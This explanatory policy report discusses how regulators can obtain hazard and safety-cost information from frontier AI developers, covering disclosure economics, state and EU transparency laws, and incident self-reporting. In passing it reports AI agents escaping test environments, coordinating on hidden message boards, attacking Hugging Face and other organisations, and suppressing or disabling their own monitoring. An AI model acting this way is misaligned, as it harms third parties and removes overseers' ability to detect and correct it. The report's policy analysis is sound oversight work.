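# How governments can learn about the hazards and safety costs of AI systems from developers who know more

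## What regulators need to know and why developers know it first

Information asymmetry means that one party knows relevant facts that another does not. In AI regulation, the better-informed party is usually the developer. A frontier developer, meaning a company that trains the most capable general-purpose AI models, runs the first tests on a new model, watches its own staff use it and keeps the records of what went wrong. Government officials see the model later and from outside, but must decide whether it needs limits. To decide, they need hazard information, meaning facts about what a system can do, tends to do and has done that bear on the harm it could cause, including how well its safeguards work. They also need some idea of the safety cost, which is what a developer gives up in money, time, computing power or performance to reduce a hazard by a given amount.

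Regulators in other industries face the same problem and have older ways of handling it. Kolt, Anderljung and colleagues (2024) point out in *Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development* that aviation regulators may carry out sweeping inspections of new aircraft technology and that financial regulators get privileged access to new financial products. Because legislators lacked comparable knowledge of AI, early drafts of the EU's AI Act did not address foundation models, the general-purpose models on which many AI products now run.

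### The EU and Mythos

On 7 April 2026 the US developer Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model able to find and exploit flaws in major operating systems and web browsers that their makers did not know about. Instead of releasing it generally, Anthropic gave it to selected partners for defensive work. The European Union already had an AI law and an AI Office to supervise it, but the Office could not enforce the rules for general-purpose models until August. In May the European Commission still had no hands-on access to Mythos. The Decoder, in *The EU wants to regulate AI but needs OpenAI and Anthropic*, reported that officials had held "four to five meetings" with Anthropic and that the Commission's spokesperson would not speculate on whether access would follow. OpenAI had offered the Commission its own GPT-5.5 Cyber without being asked.

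Among European authorities, only the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had tried Mythos directly. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* reports that the model solved 73% of expert-level hacking exercises, which no model could complete before April 2025. In 3 of 10 attempts, it completed all 32 steps of a simulated attack on a corporate network, which AISI estimates would take a human 20 hours. The simulated networks had no active defenders and no penalty for setting off alarms, so the testers could not say whether Mythos would get into a well-defended system. Commission officials could read all this in AISI's summary, but without the model they could not repeat the tests or try it against a defended network.

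StartupCafe's *Anthropic va oferi Uniunii Europene acces la modelul avansat de inteligenţă artificială* relayed a CNBC report that EU access also needed the approval of the US administration, which at first opposed giving the model to foreign governments. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), Anthropic proposed access for ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, in late May, and they negotiated its type and scope for months. By 10 September ENISA was testing a successor, Mythos 5, but it did not get the newest version, Mythos 5.1. Bloomberg's source said AISI did not get that version either, so an agency with access to one version cannot be sure of getting the next. Just Security's *The Governance Gap Mythos Exposed* had concluded in the spring that governments were relying on a company's goodwill.

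### What there is to know, and who knows it

A regulator in the Commission's position needs six kinds of information, which differ in who gets them first and when they come to exist.

| Kind of information | Who holds it first | When it comes into being |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities: what the system can do | The developer's testing staff, then outside testers with access | During training, and again after release as users find new methods |
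| Behavioural tendencies: what the system does when nobody has told it to, or against instructions | Staff who run behavioural tests and read the system's logs | During training and internal use; some tendencies appear only in long, realistic tasks |
| Strength of safeguards | The developer's security staff and the outsiders who attack the safeguards | Shortly before release, and whenever somebody finds a way round them |
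| Internal use: what the developer's own staff do with the system | The developer alone | From the first day of use, often before the public knows that the system exists |
| Past incidents | The developer if it is monitoring well, otherwise the victim | At the event itself, though discovery may come much later |
| Safety costs | The developer's engineers and managers, often as rough estimates | When the developer tries or prices a safeguard |

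Kolt and colleagues drew up a similar list for a scheme for reporting to governments. It includes near misses and failures of a company's internal safety procedures, but it omits safety costs, which are the hardest item in the table for an outsider to check.

Most public debate about an AI model starts with its release, so the developer's earlier internal use is easy to overlook. Anthropic wrote in the system card for Mythos Preview, a document describing the model's tests and behaviour, that an early version went into internal use on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the public announcement. The company had arranged a 24-hour review before that use began, because early signs in training suggested a very capable model. The same document describes snapshots of the model from different points in training and a version without any safeguards, which Anthropic used for part of its risk assessment.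 An outside tester who receives only the finished product does not see these other versions.

The record of incidents has gaps even where the law requires companies to report them. In the summer of 2026, AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) broke out of test environments at OpenAI and Anthropic and attacked other organisations. That November, Henna Virkkunen, the European Commission's executive vice-president for technology, told Portuguese journalists that the companies had filed reports but the Commission had no overall view, according to ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026). The Commission had learned of some cases from the press and was asking how many incidents there had been and which had happened in Europe. DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic* reports that she also said the companies themselves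 sometimes seem unaware of what their agents are doing.

### Hidden information, hidden action and shared ignorance

Virkkunen's remarks mix problems that need different remedies. One is that a developer may know a fact and not tell the regulator, which economists call hidden information. In the six weeks before Mythos Preview was announced, Anthropic's staff were working with a model whose hacking ability had jumped, and governments that were not among the company's chosen testers had no way to learn this. The problem can arise without anyone acting in bad faith. The remedy is to get the fact to the regulator, whether through a legal duty, an inspection or a reward for candour.

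Hidden action is different because the missing fact concerns the developer's own conduct. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, observes that developers decide what "safe" means, which evaluation counts as conclusive and when to stop testing, but do not have to disclose these as decisions. Suppose one company looks for dangerous behaviour for a week and another for two months. Both can truthfully write that they tested the model and found nothing alarming. A regulator cannot tell them apart by good outcomes either, since a poorly tested model may cause no harm for a long time. The regulator can respond by watching the work, requiring records of it, or making the developer bear the loss when harm occurs, so that carelessness is expensive even if nobody sees it. Martino Lena proposes a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them.

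Under shared ignorance, no one has the answer yet. For example, The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model to clear all cyberattack* reports that AISI estimated in November 2025 that AI hacking ability was doubling every eight months, cut the figure to 4.7 months by February 2026, and then found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had substantially exceeded even the faster trend. Developers are often no better placed. Anthropic wrote that Mythos Preview had outgrown many of the company's most objective tests, that its judgements of the model's capability relied increasingly on subjective impressions, and that it had found oversights late in the evaluation that could have made it underestimate the model. "We are not confident that we have identified all issues along these lines," the company added. A duty to disclose can't produce knowledge that nobody has, so somebody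 has to do the research. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) warns that if legislators wait for proof of harm and postpone the rules that would produce evidence, the evidence becomes harder to gather.

A single incident can involve all of these conditions. Bloomberg reports that OpenAI's agents coordinated on undetected message boards for months before they hacked Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. During that time, neither the company nor the regulator knew about the boards, so even an honest reply to a demand for documents in, say, the second month would have revealed nothing about them. Once OpenAI found the boards, it knew things that officials didn't. No outsider had observed how carefully it monitored its agents beforehand.

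### Some terms from economics

How a regulator can use a developer's statement depends first on whether the regulator can check it. Information is verifiable if the receiver can check it, so the sender can withhold it but cannot successfully falsify it. For example, a tester who has the model and the simulation can verify that Mythos completed a given simulated attack in 3 of 10 attempts, but can't verify a developer's forecast that a new safeguard would set the developer back four months.

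Whether a regulator or other outsider can check a developer's claim depends on their access. When sceptics argued that Anthropic had exaggerated the powers of Mythos, the research organisation Epoch AI tried to settle the matter in *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* by collecting whatever public evidence it could find, whereas AISI could run the model. Developers may have reasons to overstate a hazard as well as to hide it, since an alarming capability can also serve as advertising. Claims about safety are even harder for outsiders to check. *Catastrophic Liability* (2025) describes AI development as so opaque that it is difficult or impossible to assess whether the measures companies report reduce the main risks.

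Where checking is impossible or too expensive, the regulator has to make honesty in the company's interest. A rule is incentive-compatible if a company does best for itself by acting on what it truly knows. For instance, if the fine is €1 million for an incident the company reports and €20 million for one it is caught concealing, reporting is cheaper as long as the company expects a more than 1 in 20 chance of being caught.

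A scheme must also satisfy the participation constraint, which requires that a company do at least as well by joining as by staying out. Few companies will join a voluntary test programme that delays every release by three months and offers nothing in return. The Commission faced this constraint in May 2026, when any arrangement over Mythos had to suit Anthropic. The constraint still applies under a legal duty, but staying out becomes less attractive because it may mean leaving the market, which is a heavy loss when the market is as large as the EU.

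A regulator may have to leave a better-informed company some advantage, called an information rent, to induce it to reveal what it knows. Suppose a safeguard costs one developer €2 million and another €5 million, and the regulator wants to pay both to install it but cannot tell which is which. It must offer each €5 million, and the low-cost developer keeps €3 million because it could have claimed the higher cost. Regulators tend to dislike such payments, but it may be worse to offer less and lose the high-cost developer, or to spend money finding out the true costs.

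### Why developers hold back

Developers have four main reasons for withholding information, though they don't always state them. These are trade secrets, security, competition and liability, and each calls for a different response.

Protecting trade secrets is a good reason for developers to keep training methods from rivals, but a weak reason to keep them from a government agency that can protect them. Kolt and colleagues therefore propose that commercially sensitive material on development and deployment go only to government, while findings about risks, harms and mitigations also go to independent experts and to developers who contribute information of their own. They admit that the two categories overlap, since a technique for making a model behave well may be both a safety measure and a commercial advantage.

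The case for secrecy on security grounds is stronger, and it can hold against governments too. A detailed account of how to defeat a safeguard helps attackers, and giving officials a copy of a dangerous model creates one more copy to steal. Just Security mentions reports that unauthorised users had gained access to Mythos within weeks of its announcement. The Decoder noted that the Commission's spokesperson offered no specifics when journalists asked how it would protect a model it received. A developer may reasonably refuse to share information with an agency that cannot keep its systems safe, but this objection no longer applies once the agency can protect what it receives. Kolt and colleagues accordingly put information security first among their requirements for government recipients, which also include technical competence, the capacity to act on a report and independence.

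Competition gives developers a reason to disclose less about hazards and to look less hard for them. *Catastrophic Liability* argues that it rewards companies for advancing capabilities quickly at the expense of thorough safety practices. A company that alone publishes a worrying result may lose customers to one that never ran the test. Developers can legitimately object that this is unfair, but their objection supports a rule that binds every developer and does not entitle any of them to withhold results.

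Liability can also discourage developers from investigating risks. A written finding that a model is dangerous can become evidence in a lawsuit, and a company that did not investigate has no such finding for a court to demand. This does not justify hiding a known hazard from a regulator, but the law is defective wherever it leaves a company that studies its risks carefully worse off than one that avoids the subject. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) suggests that developers would gain some protection from litigation by publishing their safety practices and having others verify them.

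### Four ways to manage what others know

Concealment is only one way a company can handle unwelcome knowledge. *Harmful Information Management Practices in Frontier AI Development* (Ezell and Bucknall, 2025) draws on the history of the tobacco, pharmaceutical and chemical industries to distinguish four types of practice that can obstruct oversight.

Information generation concerns what research a company does and how. An AI developer could, for example, test a model only with its safeguards on and so never learn what a thief could do with the safeguards removed. The developer would then know as little about that danger as the regulator, and an inspector would find no evidence of it.

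Information visibility concerns who can see the results, both inside and outside the company. In 2005, DuPont agreed to a $16.5 million settlement over the US Environmental Protection Agency's charges that it had failed for years to report what it knew about the risks of PFOA, a chemical used to make non-stick coatings. An AI developer could similarly keep a bad test result from a regulator by confining it to a small team, so that the employees who deal with the regulator can truthfully say they have not heard of it.

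Even when evidence is public, a company can try to influence its perceived credibility. Tobacco is the standard example. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) describes how cigarette companies learned from internal research that their products caused cancer, but kept selling them and funded denial campaigns for decades. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* concludes from the same history that transparency alone is insufficient, because companies can distort public understanding even when the evidence is available. Litigation eventually revealed what the companies knew, but only after the damage to public health.

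Finally, information acknowledgment is about whether a company recognises a risk at all. *The AI Risk Spectrum* cites the painkiller OxyContin, whose maker learned of the danger of addiction from clinical trials but kept marketing the drug aggressively. The AI equivalent would be a developer that gets a worrying test result and describes it in its risk assessment as an artefact of the test.

The precedents show that companies have done these things under commercial pressure, but they are not evidence that AI developers do them now. Ezell and Bucknall claim only that developers may have incentives to. Anthropic admitted in its system card that its own evaluation had gone wrong in places. This is evidence against such behavior, at least for one company and one model, though readers cannot know what the card leaves out.

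Ezell and Bucknall list seven groups of remedies, some of which conflict. Tighter limits on confidentiality would bring out existing documents but make employees more careful about what they write down. Broader legal privilege, which keeps certain internal work out of court, would hide more documents but might encourage companies to investigate risks they would otherwise leave unexamined. Mandatory experiments don't depend on a company's willingness to investigate, but someone has to decide which experiments to order, and many of the people best able to do that work for the developers.

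## Disclosure by developers and what their silence reveals

The easiest way for a regulator to learn about hazards is to read what developers publish. Some developers publish a good deal voluntarily. Economists have a theory of why they do, which also predicts what a regulator can infer about developers that publish nothing. The theory fails in several known ways, and the disclosure laws of California, New York and the EU correct only some of those failures.

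### Why silence should give a developer away

The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate 1981 papers that a seller may be unable to hide bad news even when no law requires disclosure. Economists call this unravelling, because one disclosure forces the next.

Suppose three developers each have a new model. The expected harm is €10 million from the safe model, €40 million from the middling model and €100 million from the dangerous model. Each developer knows its own figure and can prove it at no cost. It may keep quiet, but it cannot lie. The regulator knows the three figures but not which developer has which model. The more harm the regulator expects from a model, the more heavily it restricts that model, so every developer wants the regulator's estimate to be low.

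If all three developers keep quiet, the regulator's best estimate for each model is the average, (10 + 40 + 100) / 3 = 50. The developer of the safe model can then do better by publishing, which lowers the regulator's estimate for its model from 50 to 10. The developer of the middling model can also do better, because publishing lowers its estimate from 50 to 40. Once both have published, only the developer of the dangerous model is still silent, and a regulator who has followed this reasoning estimates its model at 100, the same as if it had published.

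With a hundred models, the process takes more rounds but has the same result. Whenever the better-than-average models leave the silent group, the average of the rest gets worse, and the developer of the best remaining model then has a reason to publish. Vague statements don't help a developer either. If it proves only that the harm is "no more than 100", the regulator can ask why it didn't prove something stronger, and assume the harm is 100.

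A disclosure law would be unnecessary if regulators assumed the worst about silent developers and developers disclosed their results to avoid this. In the spring of 2025, however, Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before publishing any safety test results, and OpenAI released GPT-4.1 without a system card, although both companies had promised the White House reports on significant new models. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* points out that for weeks outsiders could not tell whether Google had found something dangerous or had not tested at all. Both models stayed on the market, and nobody assumed the worst about them.

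### What keeps silence ambiguous

Ronald Dye, an accounting scholar, analysed this kind of doubt in 1985. A company may be silent because it has nothing to report, and outsiders often cannot tell. Suppose each developer has tested its model with a probability of one half, and a developer without results cannot prove that it has none. Developers who know that their figure is 10 or 40 publish it, as before. The silent group now includes the untested developers, who are 1/2 of the total and whose models average 50. It also includes developers who tested and found 100, who are 1/2 × 1/3 = 1/6 of the total. The regulator's estimate for a silent developer is therefore

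(1/2 × 50 + 1/6 × 100) / (1/2 + 1/6) = 62.5.

A developer that knows its model is dangerous stays silent because it prefers a rating of 62.5 to one of 100. Disclosure goes no further, because the untested developers have nothing to publish. The concealment also harms them, since the regulator now rates their models at 62.5 instead of 50.

More generally, if *p* is the chance that a developer has tested, the estimate for a silent developer is (150 − 50*p*) / (3 − 2*p*).

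| Chance that a developer has tested | Regulator's estimate for a silent developer |
|---|---|
| 0% | 50 |
| 50% | 62.5 |
| 90% | 87.5 |
| 99% | 98.5 |
| 100% | 100 |

If a regulator can establish that nearly every developer has run a given test, it learns almost as much from a developer's silence as from a published result. It learns little from silence when only some developers have run the test.

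Publishing can also be expensive, mostly because rivals read it. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* (2026) quotes a legal complaint's claim that California's law on training data would provide a "roadmap" to how companies like xAI build their models. Suppose that publishing costs 35 in the three-model example. If the regulator starts with an estimate of 50 for each model, the developer of the safe model still publishes, because doing so lowers its estimate by 40. The developer of the middling model would gain only 10, so it stays silent. The regulator then takes silence to mean the average of 40 and 100, which is 70. The middling model's developer could now gain 30 by publishing, which is still less than the cost, so the regulator can't tell its model from the dangerous one. But the outcome depends on the regulator's starting estimate. If the regulator announced in advance that it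 would treat every undisclosed model as a 100, the middling model's developer would gain 60 by publishing and would accept the cost.

The argument also holds only if the regulator can verify what developers say. If developers can state any figure they like, the developer of the dangerous model will also claim 10, and the regulator must ignore all three claims and return to 50. True but selective disclosure can do similar damage when readers do not know what else the developer could have published. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) reports that several frontier models were rated "Good" or "Very Good" under ordinary use on AILuminate, a safety benchmark, but that every model tested performed less safely when testers deliberately tried to get round its defences. A developer could truthfully publish only the rating for ordinary use, and readers would not learn of the decline.

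Finally, somebody has to notice the silence and act on it. If half of a developer's audience takes silence to mean 50 and only the other half works out that it means 100, the dangerous model gets an average estimate of 75, and its developer gains by staying silent. There is some evidence that users of AI models are this inattentive. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2026) examined the 500 most-downloaded models on Hugging Face whose weights anyone can download. Nearly all had a model card, a short document describing the model, and 75% of the 500 had fields specifically about safety. But the number of downloads was not meaningfully related to how much the card covered governance and safety. The study measured coverage by counting keywords, which is crude, and people who download free models have different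 concerns from a regulator. Still, a developer of such models can't expect to gain users by disclosing more.

### Why a duty to disclose can discourage testing

Requiring developers to publish what they know can leave everyone knowing less. Steven Matthews and Andrew Postlewaite showed in 1985 that this can happen because a company considers the disclosure rule when deciding whether to test.

Suppose that disclosure is voluntary, a test costs 5 and reveals which of the three models a developer has, and outsiders cannot see whether a developer ran it. If the regulator believes that nobody tests, it takes silence to mean 50. A developer that secretly tests can then publish a result of 10 or 40 and withhold a result of 100, leaving the regulator's estimate at 50. The regulator's average estimate will be (10 + 40 + 50) / 3 = 33.3, which is 16.7 lower than if the developer had not tested. This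 gain exceeds the cost of the test, so developers test. The regulator, knowing this, becomes suspicious of silence, and the unravelling argument applies until it takes silence to mean 100.

If a law now requires developers to publish every result, and they all obey it, a test leads to an estimate of 10, 40 or 100, which averages 50. A developer that does not test also gets 50, because its silence now means only that it has not tested. Testing costs 5 and does not improve the estimate on average, so no developer tests, and the regulator learns nothing even though every developer complies with the law.

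Mitchell Polinsky and Steven Shavell reached a more qualified conclusion in a 2012 paper on the disclosure of product risks. A duty to disclose makes better use of the information companies already hold, but companies may gather more information if they are free to withhold bad results, and either effect can be larger. The example also leaves out some of AI developers' reasons to test, such as finding faults to fix and having scores to advertise. Those reasons are weakest for tests that mainly produce bad news, such as tests of a model without its safeguards, and a duty to publish the results weakens them further.

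A legislator can avoid the trap by requiring developers to run the test as well as publish its result. Developers can then no longer claim ignorance, and the regulator moves to the bottom row of the table above. But the legislator must also specify the test, because a developer could otherwise choose one with inconclusive results. For example, OpenAI published its tests of whether o1-preview, a 2024 model, could help people make biological weapons. An independent analyst quoted by Transformer could not tell from the multiple-choice questions whether the model met OpenAI's own definition of "high risk", and doubted that OpenAI could tell either.

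### What the laws make developers disclose

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect on 1 January 2026. According to National Law Review's *California Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act Establishes New Compliance Frameworks* (2026), the Act covers developers that have trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It places heavier duties on large frontier developers, which also had revenues above $500 million in the previous year.

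A large frontier developer must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and review it every year. Before it deploys a new or substantially changed model, it must publish a transparency report on the model's capabilities, its limitations and the results of safety assessments. Every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that it proposes, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of its assessments of catastrophic risk from the internal use of its models. The Act also requires incident reports and protects whistleblowers.

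The confidential summaries cover internal use that outsiders cannot otherwise see, but a quarterly schedule is slow. Anthropic used Mythos Preview internally for six weeks before announcing it, and that whole period could have fallen between two summaries. A summary's value also depends on how much the developer includes. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) proposes that developers cover the model's capabilities, how staff use it, what safety measures apply and who governs its use.

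New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, follows California's design in requiring published frameworks and private periodic reports. Illinois has passed a similar law that also requires audits. In the EU, developers can show that they comply with the AI Act by signing a Code of Practice for general-purpose models. Signatories give the AI Office a safety framework and, for each model that may pose systemic risk, a report describing the model, the risks the developer identified and the measures it took. The EU's threshold for such models is 10²⁵ training operations, a tenth of the threshold in California's SB 53, so the Code covers models trained with less computing power.

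| Document | Who sees it | Who checks it |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53 framework and transparency reports | The public, though developers may redact trade secrets and security details | Nobody routinely; the Attorney General can sue |
| SB 53 summaries of risk from internal use | The Office of Emergency Services; exempt from public-records requests | The Office, working from what the developer sends |
| RAISE Act framework and periodic reports | The public sees the framework, the state the periodic reports | A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services |
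| EU Code framework and model reports | The AI Office; the public gets a summary where this helps to assess or reduce the risks | The AI Office, with enforcement powers since August 2026 |

The weakest part of California's SB 53 is its arrangements for checking compliance. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), a paper by an advocacy group, objects that the law offers no systematic way to verify compliance, so enforcement will depend on press reports, whistleblower tips and the Attorney General's suspicions. The maximum penalty is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of annual revenue for the smallest company in the law's large category. If a false statement lets a developer avoid a delay that would cost it $10 million, a single fine will not deter it, even if it is certain to be caught.

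The law also penalises a developer for breaking its own framework, though *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) notes that what counts as a violation remains legally unclear. The penalty gives developers a reason to promise less, because a prosecutor can use a commitment to a specific test at a specific threshold against the company, while a promise of "appropriate evaluation" carries very little risk.

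### How much developers actually disclose

The longest-running measurement of disclosure is the Foundation Model Transparency Index, an academic project that scores companies on what they make public. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), its third edition, uses 100 indicators to score 13 of the 23 companies the team contacted. The indicators include training data sources, the energy used in training, risk evaluation and the handling of misuse. Seven companies filed their own transparency reports, and the team gathered the information itself for the other six, including Anthropic and xAI.

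The average score was about 41 out of 100. IBM scored 95, the highest in the project's history, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, all members of an industry body called the Frontier Model Forum, scored in the middle. The researchers suggest that these companies want to avoid a low rank but have no incentive to aim for a high one. Under the unravelling argument, a company in the middle should keep publishing as long as outsiders hold its silence against it. The scores suggest that few outsiders do.

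The average had been 37 in 2023 and 58 in 2024. Part of the sharp fall in 2025 comes from the team replacing many indicators that year, and Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* warns of this when comparing the scores. But the new indicators can't explain all of it. AI21 Labs disclosed its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025. Meta's score fell from 60 to 31, more steeply than the average. The index also counts many things that matter little to a safety regulator, such as water use, and it predates SB 53.

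Wan and colleagues found that companies usually publish tests of capabilities and risks but don't describe their methods in enough detail for outsiders to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its test material, which matters because a model that has already seen the questions will score too well.

The AI Index, an annual survey from Stanford, repeats the transparency scores without measuring them again and adds a comparison of which benchmarks developers report. Almost all report results on capabilities, but results on safety, fairness and similar qualities are sparse. According to AI News, only Claude Opus 4.5 had results on more than two of the responsible-AI benchmarks that the survey tracked, and only GPT-5.2 had a result on StrongREJECT, which tests whether a model resists attempts to extract harmful answers. Where results are missing,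 a regulator cannot compare one company's model with another's. The developer may still have tested its model, since many run tests of their own.

Both SB 53 and the EU Code rely on frameworks that developers can rewrite. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) measured how much of each rewrite a reader could learn from the developer's own account, such as a changelog or an announcement. Zhu collected the public versions of twelve developers' frameworks and traced 710 commitments through twelve revisions. The eight revisions that came with an account contained 392 material changes, such as a different threshold or a "must" that had become a "may". The accounts clearly identified 36% of these changes, named only the general area of another 34%, and omitted the remaining 30%.

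Across all twelve revisions, 75% of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. In their accounts of the revisions, the companies failed to identify 70% of the weakenings, against 52% of the strengthenings. Google DeepMind's framework, for instance, once defined a threshold for AI-driven research using the example of a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate of progress. The new version referred only to "historical rates", while the company announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. Anthropic published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the largest. Its explanation of that revision failed to clearly identify 58 of the 86 material changes.

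Zhu does not conclude that developers meant to hide anything, and the people who write changelogs may prefer to describe what they added. Language models did much of the study's coding, no human coded independently of Zhu, and the coders often disagreed about whether an account had identified a change fully or only in part. They agreed much more on which changes an account had left out entirely, so the 30% figure is more reliable than the combined 64%.

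These results are close to a study of compliance with SB 53, which requires a developer to publish a justification within 30 days of a material change to its framework. The accounts did not clearly identify 60% of the changes in three revisions before the Act took effect and 67% in five revisions after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law made disclosure worse, but they show no sign of improvement. Because a company can justify a revision in general terms without listing what it changed, Zhu proposes that the law require a list of every material change and its direction. The EU's AI Office could compare the versions itself without such a rule, since it receives each updated framework within five business days.

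California's separate law on training data, AB 2013, has produced even less detailed documents. *The Limits of AI Data Transparency Policy* describes OpenAI's filing as short and high-level, with statements such as "We also develop our systems using synthetic data." Google published one brief statement for all its generative AI services, from advertising to YouTube. Both companies posted something, as the law required, but readers learned little about the data used to train any particular model.

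### Trust but verify

Supporters of disclosure laws accept that the documents are imperfect but argue that the alternatives are worse. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, on which SB 53 draws, called its approach "trust but verify". *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report by Scott Singer and others on putting SB 53 into practice, makes the fullest case for this approach. It argues that governments risk locking in bad rules if they act early on AI and acting too late if they wait. Frontier developers have much of the expertise, so the law lets them design their own safety practices but requires them to disclose the evidence, which government bodies can then verify. On this view, SB 53 is partly a way to learn what the next law should contain.

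Mandated transparency has support across the political spectrum. The American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) calls it the right starting point for a technology that changes faster than prescriptive rules can follow. Transparency bills can also pass. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, an earlier and stricter California bill, in 2024, and the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee described SB 53 as taking "a very light-touch approach" by comparison. CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework*, which compares state and international rules up to June 2026, finds that the most demanding state bills failed while modest ones that mirror what companies already do became law. This overlap with existing practice helps explain why the laws passed, but it also suggests that they may produce little that companies were not already publishing.

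Critics object that disclosures become marketing when no one checks them. Stanford Law School's *California’s “Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act” Gap Analysis* (2026) argues that managing catastrophic risk requires demonstrated capabilities and verified compliance, whereas SB 53 provides "disclosure of intentions".

The most direct evidence for the objection comes from public procurement. The GovAI Coalition, a group of US state and local governments, asks vendors of AI systems to complete a FactSheet with 23 open-ended questions on topics such as the system's data, testing and intended use. For *Disclosure or Marketing?* (2026), Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues reviewed 39 completed FactSheets and interviewed nine people from vendors and ten from public agencies. The agencies wanted the FactSheets for risk assessment and due diligence, but vendors often treated them as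 marketing or a harmless formality. Many answers lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance that agencies need to make a decision. The coalition's own review mostly checked whether vendors had answered the questions, not whether the answers were accurate.

These vendors are mostly small companies selling to cities and counties, and the FactSheet is a voluntary form that the public can often read. A frontier developer writing a confidential report under threat of a fine has less reason to advertise and more reason to be careful. But some pressures on the vendors, such as fear of legal liability and of helping competitors, apply to frontier developers at least as strongly. Kuehnert and colleagues conclude that a FactSheet works poorly as an assessment and better as the start of a conversation, in which the agency asks follow-up questions and brings in tests or outside evaluators.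 A state office that receives a summary of internal risks every three months could use it the same way, if its staff know what to ask. One member of the Carnegie report's writing group has since joined California's Office of Emergency Services, and another has joined Anthropic.

The Carnegie paper itself says that California needs to strengthen its capacity for evaluation and that more should follow SB 53. Newsom has gone further. According to Random Length News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026), on 18 November 2026 he released recommendations, developed with a group of experts, that the state set baseline standards itself and require independent testing at every stage of a model's training, development and deployment. If California adopts them, a developer will no longer be able to explain its silence by saying that nobody ran the test.

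## Incident reports and whistleblowers

A regulator can learn things from incident reports that no developer's framework contains, because a framework describes what the company expects to go wrong, and incidents often happen in ways nobody expected. Self-reporting, in which a company tells the authorities about its own incident or violation, is the way to obtain these reports that takes the fewest government resources. But companies don't always gain by self-reporting, and the laws that require it don't cover most of the incidents that happened in 2026.

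### When reporting pays

Louis Kaplow and Steven Shavell worked out the basic condition in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior* (1994). Suppose a company has had an incident that the authorities do not know about. If it reports the incident, it pays a reduced penalty *r*. If it conceals the incident, the authorities find out with probability *p*, and the company then pays the full penalty *f*. Concealment therefore costs *pf* on average, and the company reports if

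*r* ≤ *pf*.

With a full penalty of €20 million and a 10% chance of detection, concealing an incident costs the company €2 million on average, so it reports if the reduced penalty is no more than €2 million. Kaplow and Shavell were mainly interested in what the regulator gains. A reduced penalty of exactly €2 million leaves the average cost of an incident unchanged, so the company has the same reason to prevent one, but the regulator no longer has to investigate the companies that come forward.

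For an AI developer, the fine may be the smallest part of the cost. An incident that becomes public can also lose it customers, bring lawsuits and provoke stricter laws. Call this loss *L*, and suppose that it is the same whoever reveals the incident. Reporting now costs *r* + *L*, and concealment costs *p*(*f* + *L*) on average. The company reports if

*p* ≥ (*r* + *L*) / (*f* + *L*).

Suppose that exposure of an incident costs a company $50 million, whether the company reports the incident or is caught concealing it. Suppose also that reporting carries no fine and detected concealment carries a fine of $1 million, the maximum under California's SB 53. Reporting is then cheaper on average only if the chance of detection exceeds 50/51, or about 98%. A company that expects a 10% chance of escaping detection still does better by keeping quiet, even though it would pay no fine for reporting.

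A legislator could raise the fine instead, but the amounts soon become very large.

| Chance that the authorities find out anyway | Fine for concealment at which reporting pays, if exposure costs $50 million |
|---|---|
| 98% | $1 million |
| 90% | $5.6 million |
| 50% | $50 million |
| 20% | $200 million |
| 10% | $450 million |

It may be easier to reduce what companies lose from exposure when they report. If reporting promptly cut that loss from $50 million to $10 million, a company would lose less by reporting whenever the chance of detection was above 20%, even with a fine of only $1 million. If the report were confidential and had a one in ten chance of leaking, the expected loss would be $5 million and the threshold about 10%.

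The condition assumes that the company knows about the incident. A heavier fine for concealment does not affect a company that has not noticed an incident, and it may discourage companies from looking for one. The evaluation nonprofit METR told Congress that many developers rely mainly on other AI systems to monitor the models they test, or on written instructions to restrain them (Johnson, 2026, *California sues OpenAI over AI agents’ summer hacking spree*). Such monitoring can fail. In October 2026, OpenAI disclosed that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring (Associated Press, 2026, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*).

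### What developers must report

California, New York and Illinois have passed laws that require frontier developers to report "critical safety incidents", which all three define in the same way. The EU's AI Act uses its own term, "serious incident", for the most capable general-purpose models.

| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) | EU (AI Act and Code of Practice) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A critical safety incident | A critical safety incident | Death or serious harm to health; serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure; a breach of fundamental rights law; serious harm to property or the environment |
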